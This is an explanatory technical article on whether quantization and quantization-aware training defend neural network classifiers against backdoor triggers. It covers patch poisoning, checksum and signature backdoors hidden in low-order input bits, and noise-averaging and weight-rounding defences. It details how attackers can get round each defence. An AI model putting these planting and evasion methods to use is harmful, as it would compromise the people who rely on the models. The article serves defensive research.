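# Quantization-aware training as a defence against backdoor triggers in neural network classifiers, and its limits

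## Backdoors, numerical precision and quantization-aware training

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that makes the classifier return an attacker's chosen label for any input carrying a certain mark, the *trigger*, while it labels other inputs normally. Backdoors are a practical concern because few people make their models entirely by themselves. Training data often come from strangers. Many users also pay someone else to train the network or download one already trained, and in both cases a stranger could have set the network's *weights*, the millions of numbers that determine what it computes.

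A neural network's weights, inputs and intermediate results are numbers with a limited number of digits. *Quantization* means storing or computing with far fewer digits than usual, so that every value must come from a small fixed set, or grid. Engineers do this to save memory and energy, but it might also help defend against backdoors. Some backdoors depend on very fine numerical detail, which a network trained and run on a coarse grid may be unable to represent. Quantization-aware training (QAT) is a standard way to produce a network that works well on such a grid.

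### The patch trigger

The classic demonstration comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They started with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and chose as their trigger one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, a spot that is dark in all the normal images. The recipe is simple. Pick some of the training images at random, add copies with the corner pixel lit, give the copies the label the attacker wants, and train on the mixture. People call this *poisoning* the data, and a backdoor that a model acquires this way is a *learned* backdoor. (An attacker with direct access to the model can instead *plant* one, by setting the weights or the training randomness.)

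Gu and colleagues ran the attack for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a wrong label. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor. On images with the lit pixel, the backdoored network missed the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. They then tested the attack on photographs of American traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. Depending on the sticker, the network classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attack also worked when they put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office.

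Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, write the patch trigger as a function on images:

$$\tau(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $m$ is a mask with ones where the patch sits and zeros elsewhere, $\delta$ holds the patch itself, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Two numbers then describe a backdoored classifier $f$. *Clean accuracy* is the share of the $N$ ordinary test inputs $x_i$ that get their correct label $y_i$:

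$$\text{CA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's target label $t$, counting only inputs whose true class is something else:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\mathbf{1}[f(\tau(x_i))=t]}{\#\{i: y_i\neq t\}}$$

Not every paper restricts the rate to inputs from other classes. Pandey and Ye's formula averages over all inputs, so with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on it and 0% on the version above. This difference matters little when the rate is 99%, but it matters when a paper reports that a defence has reduced the rate to 10%.

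### Rounding to a grid

Networks usually train in 32-bit floating point, or single precision, which already rounds numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give a small example in which $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes out as 0 in single precision and as 1 in double precision, because single precision has too few digits to store $2^{24}+1$ exactly. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on such details, including the precision and order of the arithmetic. A computation that needs the 1 works on one machine and fails on another. Quantization as a defence is meant to cause similar failures in a backdoor deliberately, by rounding more coarsely.

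An 8-bit grid has 256 levels and a 4-bit grid has 16. The common scheme, which Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) lay out in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, spaces the levels evenly. The gap between neighbouring levels is the *scale*, $s$, also called the step. In the version that is symmetric around zero, a value $w$ becomes

$$\hat{w} = s\cdot\text{clamp}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),\,-2^{b-1},\,2^{b-1}-1\right)$$

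where $b$ is the number of bits. In words: divide by the step, round to the nearest whole number, force the result into the range that $b$ bits can hold, and multiply back. (An asymmetric version adds a whole-number offset, which suits quantities that are never negative.) Rounding moves a value by at most $s/2$. Values beyond the end of the grid suffer *clipping*, and there the error can be any size. A wider grid clips less but needs a bigger step, so whoever quantizes a network has to trade one error against the other.

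For the weights 0.635, 0.212 and −0.038, setting the quantization step $s$ so that the largest weight falls exactly on the top level gives $s = 0.635/127 = 0.005$ for 8 bits and $s = 0.635/7 \approx 0.0907$ for 4 bits.

| Weight | Level at 8 bits | Value at 8 bits | Level at 4 bits | Value at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.635 | 127 | 0.635 | 7 | 0.635 |
| 0.212 | 42 | 0.210 | 2 | 0.181 |
| −0.038 | −8 | −0.040 | 0 | 0 |

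At 8 bits, the rounding errors are at most 0.002. At 4 bits, the smallest weight rounds to zero, and every weight between about 0.136 and 0.227 rounds to 0.181.

The step depends on the largest weight in the group as well as the number of bits. If the largest weight had been 6.35, the 8-bit step would have been 0.05, ten times larger. An attacker who sets the weights therefore has some influence over how finely the user's software rounds them.

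### Rounding after training and rounding during it

*Post-training quantization* rounds a finished full-precision network without retraining it. Rounding the weights requires no data. To choose a grid for the *activations*, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, the software usually runs a small calibration set through the network; Nagel and colleagues put the usual size at 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images. This takes little data or computation, but without retraining, the weights can't be adjusted to compensate for the rounding errors. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, found that the method works well enough for large models but considerably reduces the accuracy of small ones. One cause is the outlier problem from the example above, in which a single large weight makes the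 rounding coarser for all the others.

QAT includes rounding in the training loop. In the procedure of Jacob and colleagues, the training program keeps a floating-point copy of every weight, called the master copy. At each training step, it rounds the weights and runs a batch of examples through the network with the rounded values, also rounding the activations wherever the deployed network will round them. The loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, therefore reflects the errors that rounding causes. The program then works backwards from the loss to find how each weight should change, and applies the changes to the master copy. After training, it rounds the master weights one last time, and the deployed network uses only these rounded weights.

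The backward step has a problem. Training relies on gradients, which describe how much the loss would change if a weight moved slightly, but a slight move in a weight usually leaves its rounded value exactly where it was. The gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so nothing would ever learn. The standard fix is the *straight-through estimator*, which treats the rounding as if it had not happened:

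$$\frac{\partial\hat{w}}{\partial w} \approx \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w \text{ lies within the grid's range}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Quantization-aware training works because small updates accumulate in the master copy until they are large enough to change the rounded weight. Suppose a master weight of 0.212 rounds to 0.181 on the 4-bit grid, and each training step raises the master weight by 0.005. The rounded weight stays at 0.181 for the first two steps. After the third, the master weight is 0.227, just past the midpoint between two levels, and the rounded weight jumps to 0.272.

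The straight-through estimator is largely a heuristic. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, calls it "clearly a biased estimator" and notes that with several layers even the sign of the gradient may be wrong. Researchers have since proposed many smoother replacements. A defender's choice among them probably doesn't matter much, because Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) prove in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* that a large class of them train a network in almost the same way after adjustments to the starting weights and learning rate.

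### Inputs, weights and activations

"Quantizing the network" can mean rounding three different things, and they do different things to a backdoor.

Rounding the inputs changes the data before it reaches the network, but doesn't change the network. Any two inputs that round to the same levels become identical.

Rounding only a network's weights leaves its inputs unchanged, so a tiny difference between two inputs still passes through. For example, a weight of 0.210 turns an input difference of 0.00000001 into an output difference of 0.0000000021, which floating-point arithmetic can carry to the next layer. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) uses the term "simulated quantization" for storing numbers at low precision but calculating in floating point. Pandey and Ye's 4-bit models work this way, with rounded weights and all calculations done at 32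 bits.

Rounding the activations erases small differences at each layer, including those that earlier layers produced. Jacob and colleagues apply QAT to both weights and activations, and their deployed layers take 8-bit inputs. In other papers, "we quantized the model" may mean much less, such as rounding only the weights.

### The proposed defence

A backdoored model must contain a computation that decides whether an input carries the trigger, referred to here as the *trigger function*. A trigger function is *high-precision* if its output depends on differences smaller than the rounding step of the low-precision model. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) gives an example from a toy network that sorts points on a plane into two colours. Shifting one coordinate by about 0.000000017 makes a hidden checksum over the digits match a secret key, which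 flips the label.

The defence in its strongest form says that if the trigger function needs differences smaller than the rounding step, a model that never computes at that resolution cannot carry it out. For inputs this is a small theorem. Write $Q$ for the rounding of the input and $h$ for everything the network does afterwards, so that the model computes $h(Q(x))$. If the clean input and the triggered one round to the same thing, then

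$$Q(x)=Q(\tau(x)) \;\Rightarrow\; h(Q(x))=h(Q(\tau(x)))$$

and the trigger has no effect. It makes no difference what the weights are, how clever the attacker was or whether anybody could have found the backdoor by inspection. That last part is attractive, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows.

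Two extremely close values can still round in different directions if they lie on either side of a boundary between levels. This rarely happens by accident. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and on an 8-bit grid from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.000000017 in every value would move at least one value to a different level in roughly one image in 75, assuming that the values fall evenly between the levels. An attacker could choose values close to a boundary on purpose, but the network would then receive a change of a whole step. The trigger function would have to respond to changes of that size, which would make it a coarse trigger function, and the argument does not cover those.

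The argument is much weaker for weights. Rounding them may well break an implementation of a backdoor that needs a weight of exactly 0.2117, because that value isn't on the grid, but it doesn't rule out another implementation that survives. The attacker only needs some set of weights with the same effect, and coarse weights can combine to produce finer values. For example, two weights of 0.005 in successive layers multiply to 0.000025.

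A network with 8-bit weights and activations can still compute at a much finer resolution within each layer. In the integer scheme of Jacob and colleagues, each layer adds up its products in a 32-bit accumulator, and the *biases*, the constants added to those sums, also have 32 bits. The finer resolution lasts until the layer rounds its output. It can't recover a trigger that input rounding has already erased, but it might help the network recognise a trigger that consists of whole pixel levels and takes precise arithmetic to detect.

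QAT adds nothing to the guarantee against sub-step triggers in the input. The theorem only requires rounding at the moment of use, so post-training quantization on the same grid gives exactly the same guarantee. There are two decent arguments for QAT on other grounds. The first is that it makes coarser grids usable, and a larger step covers more triggers. Nagel and colleagues recommend QAT where post-training methods no longer work well enough, especially for activations of 4 bits and below. In the example above, going from 8 to 4 bits made the step 18 times larger.

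Rounding also changes the effect of poisoned data. Suppose the training set holds a picture of a cat with the label "cat", plus a copy with a sub-step trigger and the label "dog". After rounding, the two pictures are identical, so the network must give them the same output whatever its weights. The poisoned copy then acts as ordinary label noise. With one copy of each, the loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of one half. The attacker can still reduce clean accuracy somewhat this way, but cannot create a backdoor.

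None of this applies to the patch trigger. Lighting up a dark pixel can change its value by the full range, which is 255 steps at 8 bits and 15 at 4 bits, and a network that can read handwriting at that precision can surely detect a bright corner. If QAT helps against patches, it must be for another reason, such as the extra training disrupting the backdoor, and only experiments can show whether it does. Pandey and Ye, who tested only post-training quantization, list QAT as an open question and suggest that backdoors might develop differently under it.

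### What the user controls

Quantization-aware training can be a strong defence against backdoors or provide almost no protection, depending on when the user obtains the model. Three situations cover most cases.

In the best case, the user trains from scratch on data that may contain poison, and chooses the architecture, the training code, the random seed, the quantization grid and when rounding begins. The attacker controls only some of the examples, though that can be enough. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the attack succeeded when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. The attacker can't set weights by hand, so any backdoor must be learned. Two common practices make this case slightly less favourable. Jacob and colleagues found it useful to leave activations unrounded for the first 50 thousand to 2 million training steps, and Nagel and colleagues always start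 QAT from a network already trained at full precision. Either practice exposes a high-precision network to the poison first. A sub-step trigger still can't work once the inputs are rounded, but the model has not been trained at low precision throughout.

More often, the user receives a full-precision model and fine-tunes it with QAT. The user controls the fine-tuning data, the bit-width, the choice of what to round and the length of training, but not the starting weights, which may contain a planted backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reinforce the backdoor, but it only weakly favours removing it, because the loss never measures the model's response to triggered inputs. Gu and colleagues tested something similar at full precision by retraining the last layers of their backdoored American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy on the Swedish signs was 74.9% without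 the trigger and 61.6% with it, while a network with no backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 70.2% with the trigger present. QAT normally updates all the layers, not just the last few, so it might remove the backdoor more effectively, but this result is a reason not to assume so.

A user without labelled training data can't do QAT and must use post-training quantization instead. This is risky because an attacker who knows how the user will round can prepare for it. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) built models whose backdoor is dormant at full precision and becomes active when standard software quantizes them. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern, alongside ordinary backdoors that work at every precision.

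A user who receives an already quantized model is in the weakest position. Somebody else chose the grid, rounded the weights and kept the originals, and *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) shows that the rounding step alone is enough to insert a backdoor. 8-bit weights are therefore no evidence that a model is clean. The user still controls the device and any preprocessing, so they can round the inputs. The theorem about sub-step triggers still applies because it doesn't depend on where the weights came from. To defend against coarser triggers, the user would have to convert the weights back to floating point and fine-tune the model, as they would a full-precision model from an untrusted source, but starting from less detailed weights.

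## Constructions that hide the trigger in the last digits of the input

The guarantee against sub-step triggers matters because attackers have a reason to build them. A change to an input is usually hardest to notice in the last few digits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, opens with a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier with a backdoor, then sells a "profile-cleaning" service to applicants. A customer who wants to borrow $20,000 might learn that an application for $20,003.17 is certain to succeed.

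### A checksum as the trigger function

The simplest construction in that paper uses a checksum, a short calculation on the input whose result must match a secret. The attacker splits the input's $d$ numbers into $n$ groups $I_1,\dots,I_n$ and picks a secret random bit $v_i$ for each group. The trigger function is

$$c(x)=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bigoplus_{j\in I_i}\text{sgn}(x_j)=v_i\right)$$

Here $\text{sgn}(x_j)$ is 1 if $x_j$ is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of these signs are 1, and $\bigwedge$ means every group must match its secret bit. If they all match, the network outputs the sign of one particular coordinate, which the attacker sets to the label they want. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

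An input passes by accident with probability $2^{-n}$, which in practice never happens at the intended $n$ of around 2,048. But an attacker can easily make an input pass by flipping the sign of any one number in each group that doesn't match. This takes at most $n$ flips, plus one for the coordinate that carries the label, and doesn't change the magnitude of any number.

This checksum depends on the signs of the numbers, not their last digits. If a group contains 0.0003, the attacker can flip it to −0.0003, but both values round to zero on an 8-bit grid, so rounding the input removes the trigger. Without changing the trigger function, an attacker who knows about the grid can instead flip a different number, or push the same one more than half a step below zero. The check then works on the rounded input as well as it did before.

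Bajcsy and Bros built a checksum computed from the digits themselves. Their simulation converts the total input of each unit in the network's first layer to a string of characters, adds up the character codes and keeps the remainder after division by 256. The coordinate shift of 0.000000017 described earlier changes one total input from 2.9688094035902424 to 2.9688094069999424, which moves the checksum from 127 to the secret value of 150. The changes to the total input that activate the backdoor lie between $10^{-14}$ and $10^{-8}$. Bajcsy and Bros note that quantization and half-precision hardware leave an attacker fewer digits to modify, but they give no experimental result for this.

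The simulation runs in 64-bit floating point, and the change in the example is only $3.4\times10^{-9}$. Near 2.97, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $2.4\times10^{-7}$ apart, and neighbouring half-precision numbers are about 0.002 apart. This trigger would therefore probably disappear in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, even without quantization. The attacker could rebuild the backdoor around digits that 32-bit numbers can represent, but the changes would need to be much larger.

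A sum of digits is also a rather poor safeguard against accidental activation. If the remainders are evenly spread, about one ordinary input in 256 will match the secret value by chance. In one demonstration with a secret value of 113, 13 ordinary test points had the matching checksum and got the wrong label, which a user might notice. Deliberate activation is difficult too. Matching the secret value in all four first-layer units at once took more than 9,600 random attempts on average, even with remainders modulo 10, and the work grows with the fourth power of the modulus. The simulation therefore triggers just one unit, which usually flips the label but isn't guaranteed to.

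### Replacing the checksum with a signature

Anyone who reads the code of a checksum backdoor can find the secret, and anyone who collects enough triggered inputs can work it out. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* uses a *digital signature* to stop people working out the secret from triggered inputs. A signer uses a private signing key to compute a signature, which is a string of bits, for any message. Anyone can use the signer's published verification key to check that the signature fits the message, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the signing key.

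The backdoored classifier treats its input as three parts: $w$, which is most of the data, a single bit $y$, and a string $\sigma$ in the place where a signature might be. If $f$ is the original classifier, with outputs of +1 and −1, the backdoored version is

$$\tilde f(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ f(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

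To activate the backdoor, the attacker keeps $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to the desired answer, signs the pair and replaces $\sigma$ with the signature. With an $n$-bit signature, this changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input. If these bits are the last bits of 500 pixels, no human will see the difference.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves two properties of this construction, and both names are easy to misread. *Black-box undetectability* means that a user who can submit inputs and see the answers, but can't look inside, has no efficient way to tell the backdoored classifier from the original. The two differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so finding a difference would amount to forging one. In fact, even a user with the complete code can't find an input on which they differ. What that user may well find is the signature checker, sitting next to the classifier.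 The property protects the backdoor against testing, not against inspection. (The paper's other main construction, which tampers with the random numbers used in training, is undetectable even to inspectors.)

*Non-replicability* means that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones. The definition compares two outsiders who both have the model, one of whom can also ask the attacker for triggered versions of any inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if this access raises the chance of producing a new triggered input by at most a negligible amount. The signature construction achieves this because each signature is valid only for its own $w$, whereas the checksum construction doesn't because the same secret works for every input.

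Neither proof deals with numerical precision. The signature backdoor works on bit strings, and for real-valued inputs the paper suggests encoding part of the signature in the sign of a coordinate, or even in a whole coordinate. The construction therefore doesn't depend on the last digits, though they are a good place to hide the signature.

### Splitting each number in two

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) hide the trigger in the low-order bits of the input. They scale every input coordinate to between 0 and 1, write it in binary and keep the first $k$ bits. The attacker picks a smaller number $k'$. The first $k'$ bits of each coordinate, $x_C$, carry the information for the real task, and the remaining $k-k'$ bits, $x_{BD}$, are reserved for the backdoor. To activate it, the attacker writes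 a secret seed $s^*$ into $x_{BD}$, followed by a signature of $x_C$. The backdoored model returns the attacker's chosen output if both the seed and the signature are valid, and the normal output otherwise. Activation changes only the low-order bits, so each coordinate changes by less than $2^{-k'}$.

The seed is there to hide the backdoor from people who read the code. The model stores a scrambled version of it, made with a *pseudorandom generator*. This function stretches a short seed into a string twice as long that nobody can efficiently tell from a random one. If the stored string were random, almost certainly no seed would produce it, so the check would never succeed and the model would behave like an honest one. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the developer *obfuscates* every model before releasing it, which scrambles the code without changing what it computes. Their form of obfuscation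 guarantees that two programs of equal size and identical behaviour look alike afterwards. Therefore, no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored model from an honest obfuscated one.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider obfuscation of this kind far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove an inequality that matters for the defence. If a network's output moves by at most $L$ times the largest change in any input coordinate, then reading only the first $k$ bits of each coordinate changes the output by at most $L/2^k$.

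The defender can use the same inequality with $k'$ in place of $k$. Discarding all the backdoor's bits changes the normal output by at most $L/2^{k'}$, which for $L=4$ and $k'=7$ is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. To make the trigger less visible, the attacker has to increase $k'$, which helps the defender by lowering this bound. However, real networks can have a much larger $L$, which can make the bound too loose to be useful.

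### A working version for photographs

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) put a signature backdoor into image classifiers based on the standard ResNet-18 network. The trigger occupies the last bits of pixel values in fixed regions of the image. One region near the corner holds a message of some text and the image's true label, and another holds the signature. A program separate from the network extracts and verifies both. If the signature is valid, the program swaps the network's scores so that a wrong label ranks highest.

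They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Signature scheme | Accuracy with the mark in the wrong place | Accuracy with a valid trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The figures in the middle are essentially those of a clean model. A single wrong pixel stops the trigger. An Ed25519 signature has 512 bits and fits easily into the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Dilithium2, which is meant to resist quantum computers, needs about 19,000 bits and fits only into ImageNet images.

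This version has two weaknesses unrelated to rounding. First, reading out a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running the classifier. Black-box undetectability covers the model's outputs but not its speed, and a user would surely wonder about a classifier that slow. Second, the signature covers only the message in the corner of the image, so someone who obtained one triggered image could probably copy its last bits onto another image and trigger the backdoor there. The original construction was designed to prevent this.

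### What rounding the input destroys

Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker's image reaches the model unprocessed. If the user first drops the last four bits of every pixel, values of 180 (10110100 in binary) and 181 (10110101) both become 176 (10110000). The last bit no longer shows whether the original value was odd or even. All 512 bits of the signature then read as zero for every image, so verification fails and the classifier gives its normal answer.

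Triggers smaller than the grid's step disappear too, apart from the rare changes that cross a boundary between two levels. For a change of $10^{-8}$, with levels $1/255$ apart and values spread evenly between them, the probability of a crossing is

$$\frac{10^{-8}}{1/255}\approx 2.6\times10^{-6}$$

per coordinate. That is no use to an attacker who needs a few hundred particular bits to come out right.

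### Where the argument fails

Quantizing a network's weights does not round its input. In the version by Ngo and colleagues, the signature checker is separate from the neural network, so a user could quantize every weight in ResNet-18 without affecting the backdoor. To work as a defence, rounding has to be applied to the image before any of the attacker's code processes it.

A check built into the network doesn't need finely spaced weights, either. To find the last bit of a pixel, a network can subtract 128 if the value is at least 128, then 64 if what remains is at least 64, and so on down to 2. This leaves 1 for 181 and 0 for 180. For whole numbers, the comparison "at least 128" is the difference between two ReLU units, $\max(0,p-127)-\max(0,p-128)$. The calculation uses only whole numbers of modest size, so an 8-bit grid with a step of 1 can represent all its weights, and 8-bit activations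 can represent values from 0 to 255 exactly. A model with 8-bit weights and activations can therefore read the last bit of an 8-bit pixel without error.

This is a problem for the proposal because ordinary images are already 8-bit. An 8-bit input layer that keeps all 256 levels blocks changes of $10^{-8}$, but an ordinary image file can't contain changes that small. The layer preserves the last bit, which an attacker can change invisibly, so it does not remove the trigger that Ngo and colleagues built. To remove that trigger, the user needs a grid coarser than the image's own.

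The attacker can respond to a coarser grid by moving the check to the lowest bit that survives. If the user drops four bits, that is the bit worth 16. Flipping only that bit in a pixel with value 180 gives 164, a change of 16 levels, which might show up as speckle. But the attacker only has to cross the nearest rounding boundary. Lowering the pixel to 175 is enough, because 175 rounds down to 160, while 180 rounds down to 176.

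The attacker can make the changes smaller still by grouping pixel values, as in the checksum. If five values jointly carry one bit of the signature, the attacker can change whichever is closest to a boundary. A 512-bit signature then uses 2,560 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and leaves 512 for the message. The averages below are for evenly spread pixel values, excluding very dark and very bright pixels.

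| Bits the user drops | Levels left | Average change to flip a bit in a fixed pixel | Average change with a choice of five pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 32 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

An attacker who expects coarse input rounding can get around it by making a slightly more visible change. With only 16 levels left, the attacker has to alter one pixel in about half of the 512 groups, by an average of two steps out of 255. Few people would notice this in a photograph, so coarse rounding is mainly effective against attackers who didn't expect it.

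Bogdanov and colleagues designed their backdoor from the start for whole-number inputs such as pixels. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix $A$ that training does not change. The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to an image $x$ changes every pixel by one level, but $A(x+z)$ is nearly equal to $Ax$, so the output barely changes.

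This makes the network respond the same way to two different inputs, which is the opposite of flipping a label and could help someone forge a match or get past a filter. Dropping bits isn't a reliable defence here either. If the user drops four bits, the attacker can add $16z$ instead, because $A(16z)$ is still close to zero, though a change of 16 levels in every pixel is much easier to see.

In this backdoor the fine detail is in the weights, where $Az$ has to cancel almost perfectly. The paper's only claim about finite precision is that its calculations still work with a number of bits that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Rounding $A$ to 8 bits would presumably spoil the cancellation, unless the attacker knew the quantization grid and managed to build $A$ from values on it.

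### Adding noise instead

An attacker can place pixels right next to the fixed boundaries used in input rounding, but random noise has no such boundaries. Kalavasis and colleagues call random noise the obvious defence against their attack, since it would scramble the low-order bits, but they expect that modified attacks could get around it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* analyses the idea under the name of evaluation-time immunization. The user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input, runs the suspect model $f$, repeats this many times and averages the outputs. If $f$ gives values between −1 and 1, the averaged model $\bar f$ satisfies

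$$|\bar f(x)-\bar f(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for any two inputs. This holds whatever the attacker did to the weights. The cost is some accuracy. If the correct answers vary smoothly, with slope at most $L$, and the inputs are spread uniformly over some region, the average error grows by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the user can measure the accuracy of the averaged model directly, and the first inequality doesn't need them.

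The bound's usefulness depends heavily on the trigger. In a CIFAR-10 image scaled from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 values by $10^{-8}$ moves the image a distance of about $5.5\times10^{-7}$. Even faint noise with $\sigma=0.01$ then limits the effect on the output to about 0.0002, which is negligible. But a signature that changes the last bit of 256 values moves the image by 0.063. To guarantee an effect below 1, half of the full range, the user needs $\sigma$ of about 0.25, or 64 pixel levels, which would ruin many pictures.

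Far less noise would stop Ngo and colleagues' trigger, which a single wrong pixel can break. It would also weaken attacks that nudge pixels just across a rounding boundary, since many of those pixels would fall back. But according to the 2022 paper, adding an error-correcting code to the signature keeps it readable despite some damage, as long as the trigger is large compared with the noise. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can therefore plan for the noise.

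The averaging also takes much more computation than rounding, which needs only one run of the model per input. The authors call the averaging procedure extremely efficient, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the input. But by their own bound, getting within 0.01 of the true average with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 runs per input. Accepting an error of 0.1 reduces this to about 1,060.

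Bajcsy and Bros simulate a related defence that compares a test point with the training points around it and changes its label if most of them have a different one. This works when the classes are well separated but fails for patterns such as interleaved spirals, where the nearest points often belong to the other class.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same cryptographers, states more bluntly that using noise to average over nearby points is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. This is consistent with the inequality above, which guarantees only that nearby inputs get similar answers. An attacker who cares about one input, such as a particular person's tax return, can corrupt the model's answers everywhere around it, so that they are similar but all wrong. Input rounding has the same weakness, because it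 also replaces an input with a close neighbour.

Their alternative is to query the model at random points far from the input and reconstruct the answer from the results. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$ and then add the two results, and takes the majority answer over many choices of $u$. Corrupting only the answer for $x+y$ doesn't help an attacker, because the user almost never asks for it directly. The method needs no access to the weights and works however fine or coarse the trigger is, but it requires the correct answers to have a known structure that allows this reconstruction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for labels that are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple functions of bits,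 such as shallow decision trees, but nobody has shown that the labels of photographs have such a structure.

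## Theory of how much weight rounding a backdoor withstands

Rounding the weights changes the network itself, so in principle it could disable a backdoor with a trigger of any size, whereas rounding the input can stop only small triggers. Whether it does depends on how much rounding the weights changes the network's output on triggered inputs.

### The margin

A classifier computes a score for each label, called a *logit*, and returns the label with the highest one. The *margin* is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. On a triggered input, the attacker's label has the highest logit. Rounding the weights shifts all the logits, and the backdoor fails on that input only if the shifts eliminate the margin.

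*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* proves a bound on when this can happen. Let $\gamma$ be the margin on some input, and let $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ be the total size of the weight change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the logits, taken together as a vector, move by at most $L$ times that size. Then the label can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$$

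The $\sqrt2$ appears because the top class's score can fall while the runner-up's rises. The paper uses the bound to show when a dormant backdoor must stay dormant under compression. The same bound applies to an active backdoor, which must stay active if its margin exceeds the right-hand side.

In a small example, the final layer receives three features from a triggered image, with values 1, 2 and 2. The weights for the attacker's label are 0.635, 0.212 and −0.038, as in the earlier rounding example, and the weights for the runner-up are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. The logits are 0.983 and 0.6, so the margin is 0.383. For a single layer, $L$ is the Euclidean norm of the feature vector, here 3, so the weights have to move by at least $0.383/(3\sqrt2)\approx0.090$ to change the label.

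| Bits | Size of the weight change | Largest possible change in margin | Actual margin after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.25 | 0.454 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.59 | 0.423 |

The backdoor is certain to survive at 8 and 4 bits. At 3 bits the bound no longer guarantees survival, but the margin actually went up. A weight change of sufficient size also needs the right direction, and the paper gives an exact formula for the most efficient one. If the layer's input is $z$ and its output has to move by $\Delta u$, the smallest change to the weights is

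$$\Delta W^{*}=\frac{\Delta u\,z^{\top}}{\lVert z\rVert^{2}}$$

provided that the later layers are locally invertible. Each row of weights has to move in proportion to the features. Rounding errors have no particular reason to line up this way.

The difference is large in a full-sized network. For one image in a ResNet-18 with a margin of 2.55, the paper estimated $L$ at about 564, so the bound guarantees that the label won't change only if the total weight change is below 0.0032. Rounding all 11 million or so weights with a step of 0.001 produces a total change of about 0.96, 300 times that limit. But if the errors behave like independent random numbers, most of them cancel, and the margin typically moves by no more than about 0.23. With a step 18 times larger, as in going from 8 to 4 bits, this estimate rises to about 4, which exceeds the margin, so the label could change. These rough figures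 suggest that 8-bit rounding usually leaves a confident backdoor intact and that 4-bit rounding might not.

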